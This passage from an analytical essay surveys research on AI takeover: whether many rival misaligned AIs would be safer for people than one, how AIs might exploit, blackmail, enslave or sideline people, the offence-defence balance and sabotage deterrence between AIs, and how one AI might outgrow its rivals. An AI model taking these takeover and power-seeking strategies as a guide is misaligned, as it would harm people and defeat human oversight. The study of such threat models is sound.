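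The argument also depends on there being many AIs. The chance that at least one is aligned is only 27% with three AIs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. These figures assume that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If all ten developers made the same mistake in training, a group of ten AIs would be no more likely than a single AI to include an aligned one.

People could become casualties of a long war between AIs, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that gambling on a single AI might be safer if such a war were likely enough. Suppose people had a 10% chance of surviving under a single AI, a 50% chance among many AIs at peace, and a 5% chance among many AIs at war. Many AIs would then be safer than one unless the chance of a lasting war was above about 89%. But if people had only a 15% chance of surviving even in peace, a 50% chance of war would make the two options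 equally safe.

### Would the AIs rather leave people alone?

An AI that could destroy people might not do so. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away and, in return, catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People mostly keep away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. A more capable AI could wipe people out more easily, but it could also avoid them or work with them more easily. Brennan-Marquez concludes that an AI's power alone doesn't make destruction its most likely choice.

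This is a good reply to anyone who treats the ability to destroy people as proof of a plan to do so. The examples from nature are less reassuring, because people and plankton rarely need the same things. Animals that live where people want to farm are a closer comparison, and Brennan-Marquez accepts that people have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning to. Avoidance is also harder when AIs have rivals, because one AI can take any land that another leaves to people.

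Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from Fearon's bargaining theory but is more pessimistic. He expects AIs and people to misjudge each other badly. Some leaders may assume that AIs will always obey and see no need to bargain with them. An agreement about an off-switch would also be hard to reach, because accepting the switch would leave the AIs less able to defend the rest of the deal.

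Goldstein's most distinctive argument is that a war between humans and AIs may be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies often limit their wars by each sparing something that both sides have, such as cities or civilians. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing of that kind to spare in return.

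Two rival AIs could agree to spare each other's data centres, since both would have them, but neither would have hospitals or children to protect. Some people might benefit from such a truce by accident, because data centres are often in or near cities. But the AIs could still attack water supplies and farms that neither of them needed.

Goldstein thinks trade would give both sides more to lose from a war. But he limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because losses from fighting would matter little to a vastly stronger side. In a fast takeoff, AIs might pass through that range within weeks.

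### How long would people stay useful?

AIs could become superintelligent long before they had enough robots to replace human workers, so people might still have something to bargain with during a fast contest. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra measures how much an industry depends on people by how far its output would fall if they all stopped working. Today every major industry would stop completely. At a point she calls adequacy, machines could just about keep an industry going alone. At parity, losing the machines would do more harm than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse. A general strike would be a serious threat to AIs before adequacy, but it would help them after supremacy.

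In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AIs self-sufficient if they could survive and multiply after every person had died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she thinks AIs will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee points out that even a nearly automated economy needs people in many places, for example to repair equipment at a mine in Chile. Robots may also break down too often to be worth using, and much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AIs in that knowledge, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves.

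Damon Binder's calculations in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) suggest that human labour would stay valuable for at least a few years. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, according to Binder, but most of the factories needed to build such robots don't exist yet, and doubling the economy's total output would take several years. Factories might even hire more people in the meantime. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people could keep some essential physical jobs much longer if automating them took a great deal of computing power.

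On these estimates, AIs that fought each other for a few months would still need some people throughout, but not everyone. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs. If the number were 20 million, AIs would need about one person in 400. They could feed and guard those workers and let the rest go hungry, and a strike by the rest would make no difference. Cotra notes that once AIs needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a few defectors or people acting under threat might be enough to sustain them.

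People also have things to offer besides labour.

| What people have | Why a rival AI would want it | What would end its value | Whose help the AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | To repair power lines and build robots | Enough reliable robots | Millions of workers at first |
| Physical access | To enter a data centre or cut off a rival's power | Machines that guard and run the site | A few technicians |
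| Legal authority | To get permits, contracts and police protection | Weapons that no longer depend on human orders | A few officials |
| Votes | To put friendly officials in office | A contest that ends before the next election | Millions of voters |

Legal authority and physical access could be extremely valuable to rival AIs in the first weeks, but few people have them. If three AIs wanted the same grid operator's help, they might make him rich without benefiting the city he supplied. An AI could also blackmail him, which might be cheaper than paying him. Voters would have influence only if officials expected another election, which they might not if AIs were taking over the army.

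Far more people can offer labour, but they would have to withhold it together, and Thompson's fourth case simply assumes that they can. If one AI offered food and safety to anyone who broke the strike, hungry people would have a strong reason to accept. Some African rulers gained a little freedom to act by playing the European powers off against each other, but they commanded armies and could make treaties, whereas most workers would have to deal with the AIs alone.

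### Paid, but with no say

An AI could have good reason to keep people alive, and even to pay them well, without letting them decide anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which total wages never fall below their level before human-level AI, but labour's share of the economy approaches zero. If workers received 60% of all income today and output doubled every year while total wages stayed the same, their share would be less than 2% after five years. They could buy as much as before, but their share of influence would shrink, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

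The paper's forecast is more hopeful than Restrepo's. It predicts that people will remain important for checking AIs' work and taking legal responsibility for it. These roles give people influence as long as someone wants the AIs to serve human purposes. A misaligned AI might want people to check that a reactor is safe, but not whether the AI is acting in their interest.

Several outcomes that Thompson and Brennan-Marquez count as better than catastrophe would still disempower people. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if this made its slaves more productive. Brennan-Marquez suggests that AIs might domesticate people, and asks whether domestication has been so bad for Bengal cats. Even if it hasn't been, the cats don't choose where they live. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes all the important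 decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse. Planned Obsolescence also calls it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control while still needing people for physical work.

AIs would have a reason to give people some real power if people produced more when they felt secure. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest. Suppose people who fear confiscation produce 100 tons of zinc a year, and an AI takes 60. If it promised never to take more than 40%, people might open a new mine and produce 200 tons, and the AI would get 80 tons instead of 60. This would work only if people believed the promise, so the AI might let them keep some means of punishing it, such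 as control of the mine's power supply.

A mine takes years to open, so this would be little help in a contest that lasted weeks. It might matter more afterwards, if the surviving AIs felt secure but still had too few robots. People would then have to use their new power before the AIs had enough robots, because an AI that could open the mine without them would no longer need to keep its promise.

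## Does attack or defence have the advantage between superintelligent AIs?

An AI can wait years for people to open a mine if it feels safe from its rivals, but not if it expects an attack next week. How safe it feels depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending. If attackers have a large advantage, the first AI able to strike might eliminate all the others. If defenders have a large advantage, several AIs could survive for a long time, though people would not necessarily be any safer.

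### What the balance means

The *offence-defence balance* is how costly or slow a successful attack is compared with the defence that would stop it. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), measures it by how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and by whether, with the forces both already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. One measure can favour defence while the other favours attack. An AI might need to spend only $1 on defence for every $3 its rival spends on attack, but still gain by striking first if the rival could easily destroy the AI's weapons before they were used.

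Jervis, a political scientist, also asked whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fort, unlike a tank, cannot cross a border. Combining this question with whether attack or defence has the advantage gives four possible worlds.

| | Others cannot tell attack from defence | Others can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous world, since even countries that only want safety prepare to attack | Attack is tempting, but preparations for it give a warning |
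| Defence has the advantage | Countries alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe | The safest world |

Preparations for attack and defence would probably be hard to tell apart between AIs. A program that finds flaws in software can help an AI repair its own systems or break into a rival's, and an AI that buys more chips could use them for either purpose.

A country can also be safe without being able to stop an attack. If its submarines would survive a nuclear strike and fire back, its rivals have good reason not to attack. Jervis treats secure retaliation of this kind as equivalent to an advantage for defence. To retaliate securely, an AI would need something that survives the attack and can still do the attacker serious harm. A spare copy on a disk in a vault would not be enough without chips to run it and weapons.

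### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model that measures the balance in time instead of money. Two AIs, a leader and a follower, each need time T to become capable of planning an attack or a defence. The follower starts later, by a lag L. Preparing an attack takes time A, and preparing a defence takes time D. The leader can therefore strike at time T + A, and the follower is protected from time L + T + D. T appears in both, so the leader eliminates the follower if

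A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare, a defence takes 4, and the follower starts 7 days after the leader. The follower's defence would be ready on day 11, but the leader strikes on day 10, so the follower loses even though defending takes less than half as long as attacking. With a lag of 5 days, the defence would have been ready on day 9 and the follower would have survived. If the follower attacked instead, it would succeed only if the lag plus the attack time (L + A) were less than the leader's defence time (D), which is far harder to achieve.

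Nobody knows how long these steps would take, but a rough idea of their relative lengths is enough for an estimate. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader is certain to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader eliminate the follower? |
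|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together outlast the attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together outlast the attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, so this person should put the chance of a single survivor at 92% or more.

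In two further examples, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use bell curves to represent uncertainty about the lag, the attack time and the defence time. If the averages are 60, 6 and 3 days respectively, the follower needs 63 days to protect itself but has only 6, so a single survivor is nearly certain. If they are 15, 30 and 3 days, the follower is ready after 18 days, 12 days before the attack, and the chance of a single survivor is about 0.003.

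That last figure is so low partly because the example assumes precise estimates, with a standard deviation (typical error) of only 3 days each for the lag and the attack. With 15 days each, the chance would be about 29%. The model is more useful for showing which times matter than for forecasting a result.

The lag is the easiest of the three to connect to what developers do. In Veld's story, the leading company's competitors are a month behind. If a defence takes 3 days to prepare, the leader would win if it could prepare an attack in under 33 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more developers join the race, and to grow if AI improves in sudden jumps.

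Theft could also shorten the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that developers cannot currently stop a determined government from stealing their models, so competitors may always be able to catch up. Theft would help a government more than a misaligned AI, because an AI that stole the leader's model and ran it unchanged would be running another copy of its enemy.

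Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein circulated the paper as a draft for comments and seem never to have published a later version. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, doesn't include it among Goldstein's publications, and the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* page lists it without a journal.

### When would the leader hold back?

An AI that could win might still not attack. Suppose it values ruling alone at 100, living alongside its rival at 50, and attacking without success at 40. It should attack if its chance of winning is above one in six, because 1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 40 = 50. If its rival would retaliate after a failed attack and leave it with nothing, it would need a chance above 50%.

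An AI may also not know whether it is the leader. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being ahead, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 10, so even the follower can protect itself in time. The AI is sure of 50 if it defends. If both AIs attack, the leader gets 100 and the follower gets nothing, so attacking is also worth 50 on average. If the AI attacks and its rival defends, it gets only 40. It should therefore defend if there is any chance that its rival will too.

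This works only if the follower can finish its defence before an attack is complete. If an attack took 20 days and the follower needed 25 to protect itself, defending would be useless to an AI that turned out to be behind. With the same values, an AI unsure whether it was ahead would do better to attack, whatever its rival did.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about who leads, but they assume that the AIs cannot bargain. In Fearon's theory of war, uncertainty about a rival's strength is dangerous because it makes both sides demand too much. The same uncertainty might therefore prevent a war between AIs that cannot bargain but cause one between AIs that can.

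More rivals make total victory harder. If the leader has a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten rivals it is 35%. The leader would also have to divide its effort among more attacks, and each AI would have more potential attackers to defend against. But if all the rivals ran on the same software, the leader might defeat them all by exploiting a single flaw, however many there were. Even if the results are independent, several rivals are unlikely to survive. In the five-rival example, when the leader fails to defeat them all, only one is left about 80% of the time.

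Wars are not necessarily rarer when victory is harder. War became more likely when Chupilkin added a third agent, though those agents could not defend themselves.

### Why more effort can help the defender

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many conflicts, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first, because they can exploit gaps in the defences, and defenders later, because few gaps remain. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, but a wall twice as long would close the border.

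Their clearest example is a search for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them and the defender finds and repairs d. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

a × (N − d) / N

This is a simple *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's effort into its expected success. The table shows the results for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

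| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker until each side finds half of them, and help the defender after that. The defender also benefits if the tools lead both sides to the same flaws, because it then repairs the ones the attacker planned to use.

However, a defender may have to find almost every flaw before it is safe. In a system with 1,000 flaws, if both sides find 99% of them, the attacker still has about ten left to use. The defender also has to keep up with the attacker. If the attacker finds eight of the ten flaws in the table's system and the defender finds only four, the attacker is left with 4.8 on average, almost twice the most it could have against an equal. In a fast takeoff, a defending AI that is a few weeks behind might be at this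 disadvantage.

The period when the advantage is shifting from attack to defence could also be the most destructive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two armed states and finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attacking advantage, they need huge arsenals to deter each other, and any war they fight is large. If attack is very easy, wars are more likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. People living between rival AIs might also suffer less from a short war, although it could leave them under a single ruler.

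### Software

AI already helps both sides in cybersecurity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Google used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and repaired it before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws can also help attackers exploit them, and that AI built for defence can unpredictably shift the balance between attack and defence.

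*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) compared attack and defence in contests where AI agents attacked and defended computer systems at the same time. When defenders had to keep their services running, as a hospital or bank would, the rates at which attackers broke in and defenders succeeded were not statistically different. This counts against the idea that attackers always have the advantage, though a small difference might have gone undetected, and contest systems are easier to repair than real ones.

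By contrast, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model of financial systems in which attackers and defenders both use AI that keeps improving. In the model, the attacker's advantage in causing the most widespread failures grows over time. The faster the attacker improves, the more the defender gains by changing how the system is built.

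Fixing a software flaw can take much longer than finding it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws in place for years or decades. They may be unable to stop the machinery for an update, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. Browsers such as Chrome are safer because their makers update them often.

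A superintelligent AI could probably fix flaws in its own software within minutes, and might rewrite it and prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent. That would give it a large advantage as a defender. But its chips would still need electricity from a grid that ran on old software, and a proof would not protect it from a bribed technician or a missile.

### Disease, drones and nuclear weapons

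Attackers probably have the advantage in biological warfare. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a disease spreads by itself, while developing and distributing a cure takes a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study that also found an advantage for attackers, and says AI might increase it. This advantage hardly matters between two AIs, since neither can fall ill. A disease could harm an AI only through the people who maintain its machines, so an AI with enough robots would be at little risk if people retaliated with a disease of their own.

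Whether drone swarms favour attack or defence may depend on how many drones each side has. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that swarms may follow the same pattern as their other examples, in which growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their model of a ground invasion gives a rough idea of how. Suppose there are ten approaches to a data centre, an attacker can fit at most 100 drones into each, and it loses two drones for every defending drone it meets. The defender doesn't know which approaches the attacker will choose, so it spreads its drones evenly. With 100 drones on each side, 80 of the attacker's get through. With 300 on each side, 120 get through, and with 500, none do. Rival AIs that had to fight with the few drones already in existence might be at the earlier stage, where attackers still benefit from gaps in the defence. They could reach the later stage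 only once factories had built many more drones.

Nuclear weapons are the main example of secure retaliation, but AI might undermine that security. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile shield good enough to stop a counterstrike. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), claims that a lead of only months could be decisive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against a nuclear deterrent.

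The record of missile defence gives reason to be cautious about assuming that defence would have the advantage. The United States spent heavily on a missile shield in the 1980s and never came close to a reliable one. More investment might eventually favour the defender against drones, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it would against missiles, because an attacker can keep aiming more of them at the same target. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat missile defence efforts even if a superintelligence led them. But they add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken.

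An AI with copies in many countries might survive a nuclear strike better than a city would. It would still need chip factories and power stations, so the threat of retaliation could deter it as long as it couldn't replace them. Nuclear weapons are one of the few ways people could retaliate against an AI, although many of the victims would be human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker countries might be tempted to automate their launch decisions. If they did, people could lose control of these weapons to the AIs they were trying to deter.

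### Could AIs deter each other with sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a kind of deterrence that depends on sabotage rather than killing. If one country tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. They could begin with spying and secret interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the superpowers are already in this position. No one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

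Sabotage is in one respect a more believable threat than nuclear retaliation, because disabling a rival's project removes the danger, whereas a country that fires its missiles after an attack has already lost its cities. For the same reason, a country may be tempted to sabotage a project that was never a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree in advance on which projects are dangerous and how they would respond to each step. They also propose that AIs inspect sites and report whether each one is following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

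Rival AIs could threaten each other in much the same way, as long as they could act before the target became too strong to stop. Suppose an AI needs 20 days to notice a rival's project and 10 more to disable it. It can stop a project that would take 60 days to make the rival too strong, but not one that would take 21. Sabotage also works better against hardware than against algorithms, because a new chip factory is large and hard to hide, while an AI could store a better algorithm in many places.

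Superintelligent AIs would also use the threat for a different purpose. Governments would use it to prevent a dangerous AI from being built, whereas the AIs would use it to limit the growth of rivals that were already running and could retaliate. In Veld's story, the strike on an Elaris data centre leads first to retaliation and only later to a bargain.

Deterrence by sabotage requires everyone to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares this to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. If defence became easy, an AI would be safer from attack at first, but it could also grow behind its defences until nobody could stop it. Sabotage could probably keep the peace for a while among AIs that grew slowly and depended on a few large sites, but it would be least reliable in a fast takeoff.

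Fighting between AIs could also harm people. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities to keep people out of the line of fire. This would help protect people from missiles, but not from blackouts caused by attacks on a shared power grid.

### Safe from each other, but not for people

Two AIs could be able to defend against each other while people remained vulnerable to both. Suppose each AI needs 10 days to prepare an attack and 3 to prepare a defence, and one is 5 days behind the other. The follower is protected on day 8, before the leader can attack on day 10, so both survive. People need far longer to protect themselves and would still be vulnerable when the attack came. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, replacing a power grid's damaged transformers can take years.

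Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that their model does not naturally fit a conflict between AIs and humans. People do not go through a takeoff, so they have no lag in the model's sense, and overpowering humanity would probably be more like a conventional war than a break-in. The comparison of times therefore can't show how likely an AI would be to defeat people, though it does show why a balance between AIs would not automatically protect anyone else.

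Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses chimpanzees to make the same distinction. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans. He concludes that knowing whether one AI or many would become dominant is not enough to tell how much danger people are in.

If the AIs can defend themselves better against each other, people might even be in more danger, because the AIs would have more reason to take from people instead, as A and B take electricity from C in the earlier example.

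Some of an AI's defences would also protect people. If an AI fixed a flaw in software that hospitals also used, and shared the fix, the hospitals would be safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that automatic tools for finding and fixing flaws would make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower humanity. But a misaligned AI would have a reason to keep its fixes secret, because it could no longer exploit a flaw that everyone had fixed.

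People have one advantage over a follower in the model, because they can start preparing before the leader exists. A defence that takes three years to build is no use against an attack that takes ten days to prepare, unless people started building it three years earlier. They could replace old software in water systems, stock spare transformers and build up the capacity to make vaccines quickly without knowing which AI would threaten them. Weapons that only a superintelligence would think of are harder to prepare for, because people would have nothing comparable to test their defences against.

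## Would faster growth for the leader turn many AIs into one?

An AI that no rival could defeat might still lose most of its influence if another AI outgrew it. Suppose two AIs have perfect defences and similar resources today, but a year later one has a thousand times as many chips and factories as the other. The larger AI could then decide nearly everything without attacking anyone. This would be a peaceful form of *consolidation*, the shrinking of a group of rivals to one by conquest, faster growth or merger.

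### A lead of 20%

A simple rule for an AI's growth is

dx/dt = x^φ

where x is its resources and dx/dt is how quickly they grow. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, x^(φ − 1). If φ (phi) is 1, this rate is the same for every AI, whatever its size. If φ is below 1, bigger AIs grow proportionally more slowly. If φ is above 1, they grow proportionally faster, a condition called *increasing returns*.

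The table follows two AIs that start with 1.2 and 1.0 units of resources. The units of time are arbitrary.

| φ | Time | First AI | Second AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 26,432 | 22,026 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 253 | 44 | 5.7 |

The value of φ alone determines whether the same 20% lead nearly disappears, stays the same or grows into a huge advantage. With φ at 1.5, the first AI's resources would become infinite at about t = 1.83. That is impossible, so something has to slow the growth before then.

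Both AIs follow the same curve, and the second is always about 0.18 units of time behind, but the first grows more and more in that interval. Two companies could therefore stay three months apart for years while the gap in power between them became enormous.

Increasing returns also make one AI dominant only after a lot of growth. With φ at 1.5, the first AI has to grow tenfold before it is 1.7 times as big as the second, and nearly 9,000-fold before it holds 99% of their combined resources. If the first AI runs out of chips or electricity sooner, the second can catch up.

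Smaller AIs could also overtake the leader by merging. Under the same rule, two AIs with 1.0 unit each could pool their resources and have 87 units by t = 1.2, while an AI that started with 1.2 units and didn't merge would have 10. Increasing returns would therefore give AIs a reason to merge even if no leader pulled far ahead.

### What pushes φ up

The main reason to expect a high φ is that an AI can apply a software improvement to every chip it has. Suppose an AI with a million chips discovers how to get 1% more work out of each chip. An AI with two million chips would gain twice as much from the same discovery, and it could also run twice as many experiments. If the extra experiments doubled its rate of discovery, its percentage growth rate would double too, and φ would be 2. If many of the experiments overlapped, so that twice the chips produced only 41% more discoveries, φ would be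 1.5.

A 1989 model by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows how advantages of this kind can decide a whole market. Buyers choose between two technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but any of them will choose the other technology if it is more than ten users ahead. If buyers arrive in random order, chance eventually puts one technology more than ten users ahead, and every later buyer chooses it, even if the other is better.

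Rival AIs could benefit from similar effects. If grid operators and chip factories adapted their systems to the AI most of them already used, one early contract could bring in many others. An AI that ran more factories would also learn more about running them.

A leader could also buy up its rivals' chips, as Lifland suggests. Renting them is already possible. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it will pay up to $15 billion a year.

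Large companies and empires often lose some of these advantages because their members pursue their own interests. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren suggests that AIs might largely avoid this problem, since the parts of one AI could share a goal and exchange information far faster than people can talk. The leader could then keep its growth advantage at sizes where a human organisation would have become inefficient.

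### What holds φ down

Arthur thought that increasing returns were typical of knowledge industries such as software, while farming, mining and bulk manufacturing mostly had diminishing returns. An AI needs both kinds of industry. It can copy a better algorithm onto every chip at once, but the next power station may have to go on a worse site than the last.

Research can also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Beren leans towards diminishing returns because developers have had to keep multiplying their computing power to make steady progress. He mentions Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a possible exception. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

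Beren points out that to pull away, the leader also has to double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, an AI with a two-month lead cannot finish one round of improvement before its rivals reach the point where it started. Small software changes could be much quicker, but nobody knows how much they would improve the AI without new training.

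Leaks could cancel the advantage that research gives the leader. If the smaller AI copied every discovery immediately, both would grow at the same percentage rate, just as if φ were 1. Copying usually takes time and computing power, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. The most promising method, training a model on a better model's outputs, may cut the computing power needed several times over. Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap, partly because big developers also copy small ones.

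### Hanson against Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from a debate, begun in 2008, about whether a single project could grow so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky calls such growth "FOOM". In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expects it to take weeks or hours rather than years, and to produce an AI far smarter than anything else.

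Hanson compares this to investing in UberTool, an imaginary company that develops tools to help it make better tools, and keeps them to itself until it can take over most industries. He thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

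Yudkowsky replies that the outcome depends on how quickly a project can use its output to make its next improvement. A better computer mouse helps an engineer a little, but a better AI could replace the engineer and then design its own successor. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about an AI that can do all of its own research.

Both answers have some historical support. Hanson notes that one early form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of the others, whereas the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He thinks this is mainly because people could copy farming and industrial methods more easily. Competitors also stay closer together if they buy from each other, since a supplier gains when its customer does. Neither copying nor trade would limit the lead of an AI that kept its research secret and made its own chips.

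AI development has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have similar models, and all of them depend on chips and ideas from outside. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does most of the research, and that stage has barely begun.

### Outgrowing the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of global output without a war. Today, more output does not quickly create more workers, but once AIs and robots can do all kinds of work, a country could use its output to add labour and so produce even more. Its growth could then speed up as its economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with a curve on which φ is 2, though it acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth much.

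If countries did not trade, the biggest would eventually outgrow the others. If they do trade, the combined size of each trading group matters. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow all the others. Forethought thinks an American lead in AI could make this possible, since the United States would reach about 70% if its share of world output rose as Britain's did during the industrial revolution.

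Even then, the leader would have to accept some losses. No country can make advanced chips alone, so a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if the leader's economy later doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

Copying is the objection that worries Forethought most. American companies would want to sell their AIs abroad, where the AIs could, for example, show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Most of the new machines might then be outside the United States. The government would have to block profitable sales to prevent this, and it might not be united enough to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AIs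 had replaced human researchers, because no people would be left to leak them. A misaligned AI might have this advantage, and it would not need to persuade a divided public.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's buildings, machines and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, as Forethought first estimated for the period just after human-level AI, it would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. Its competitors would probably have caught up by then. Forethought has since become less sceptical that a company could do this, because an AI that had already greatly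 improved its own software might build factories much faster.

These calculations assume that nobody stops the leader by force. They also assume that the leader builds its own capital and seizes none of the $400 trillion, nearly all of which belongs to people today.

A group that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay together. For example, if there were 100 equal AIs, 51 of them could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until one was left. An AI that foresaw this might refuse to join the first group unless its members could bind themselves not to repeat the process.

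The leader would also need to make its advantage last. Once it reached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Forethought suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's energy while still ahead. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 60% of that energy.

### Who is ahead in late 2026?

No single developer controls most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

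| Developer | Best estimate (millions of chips) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five together probably used less than half of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips. Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. An AI that wanted to outgrow its rivals would at first depend on these owners, who could raise their prices or refuse to rent to it.

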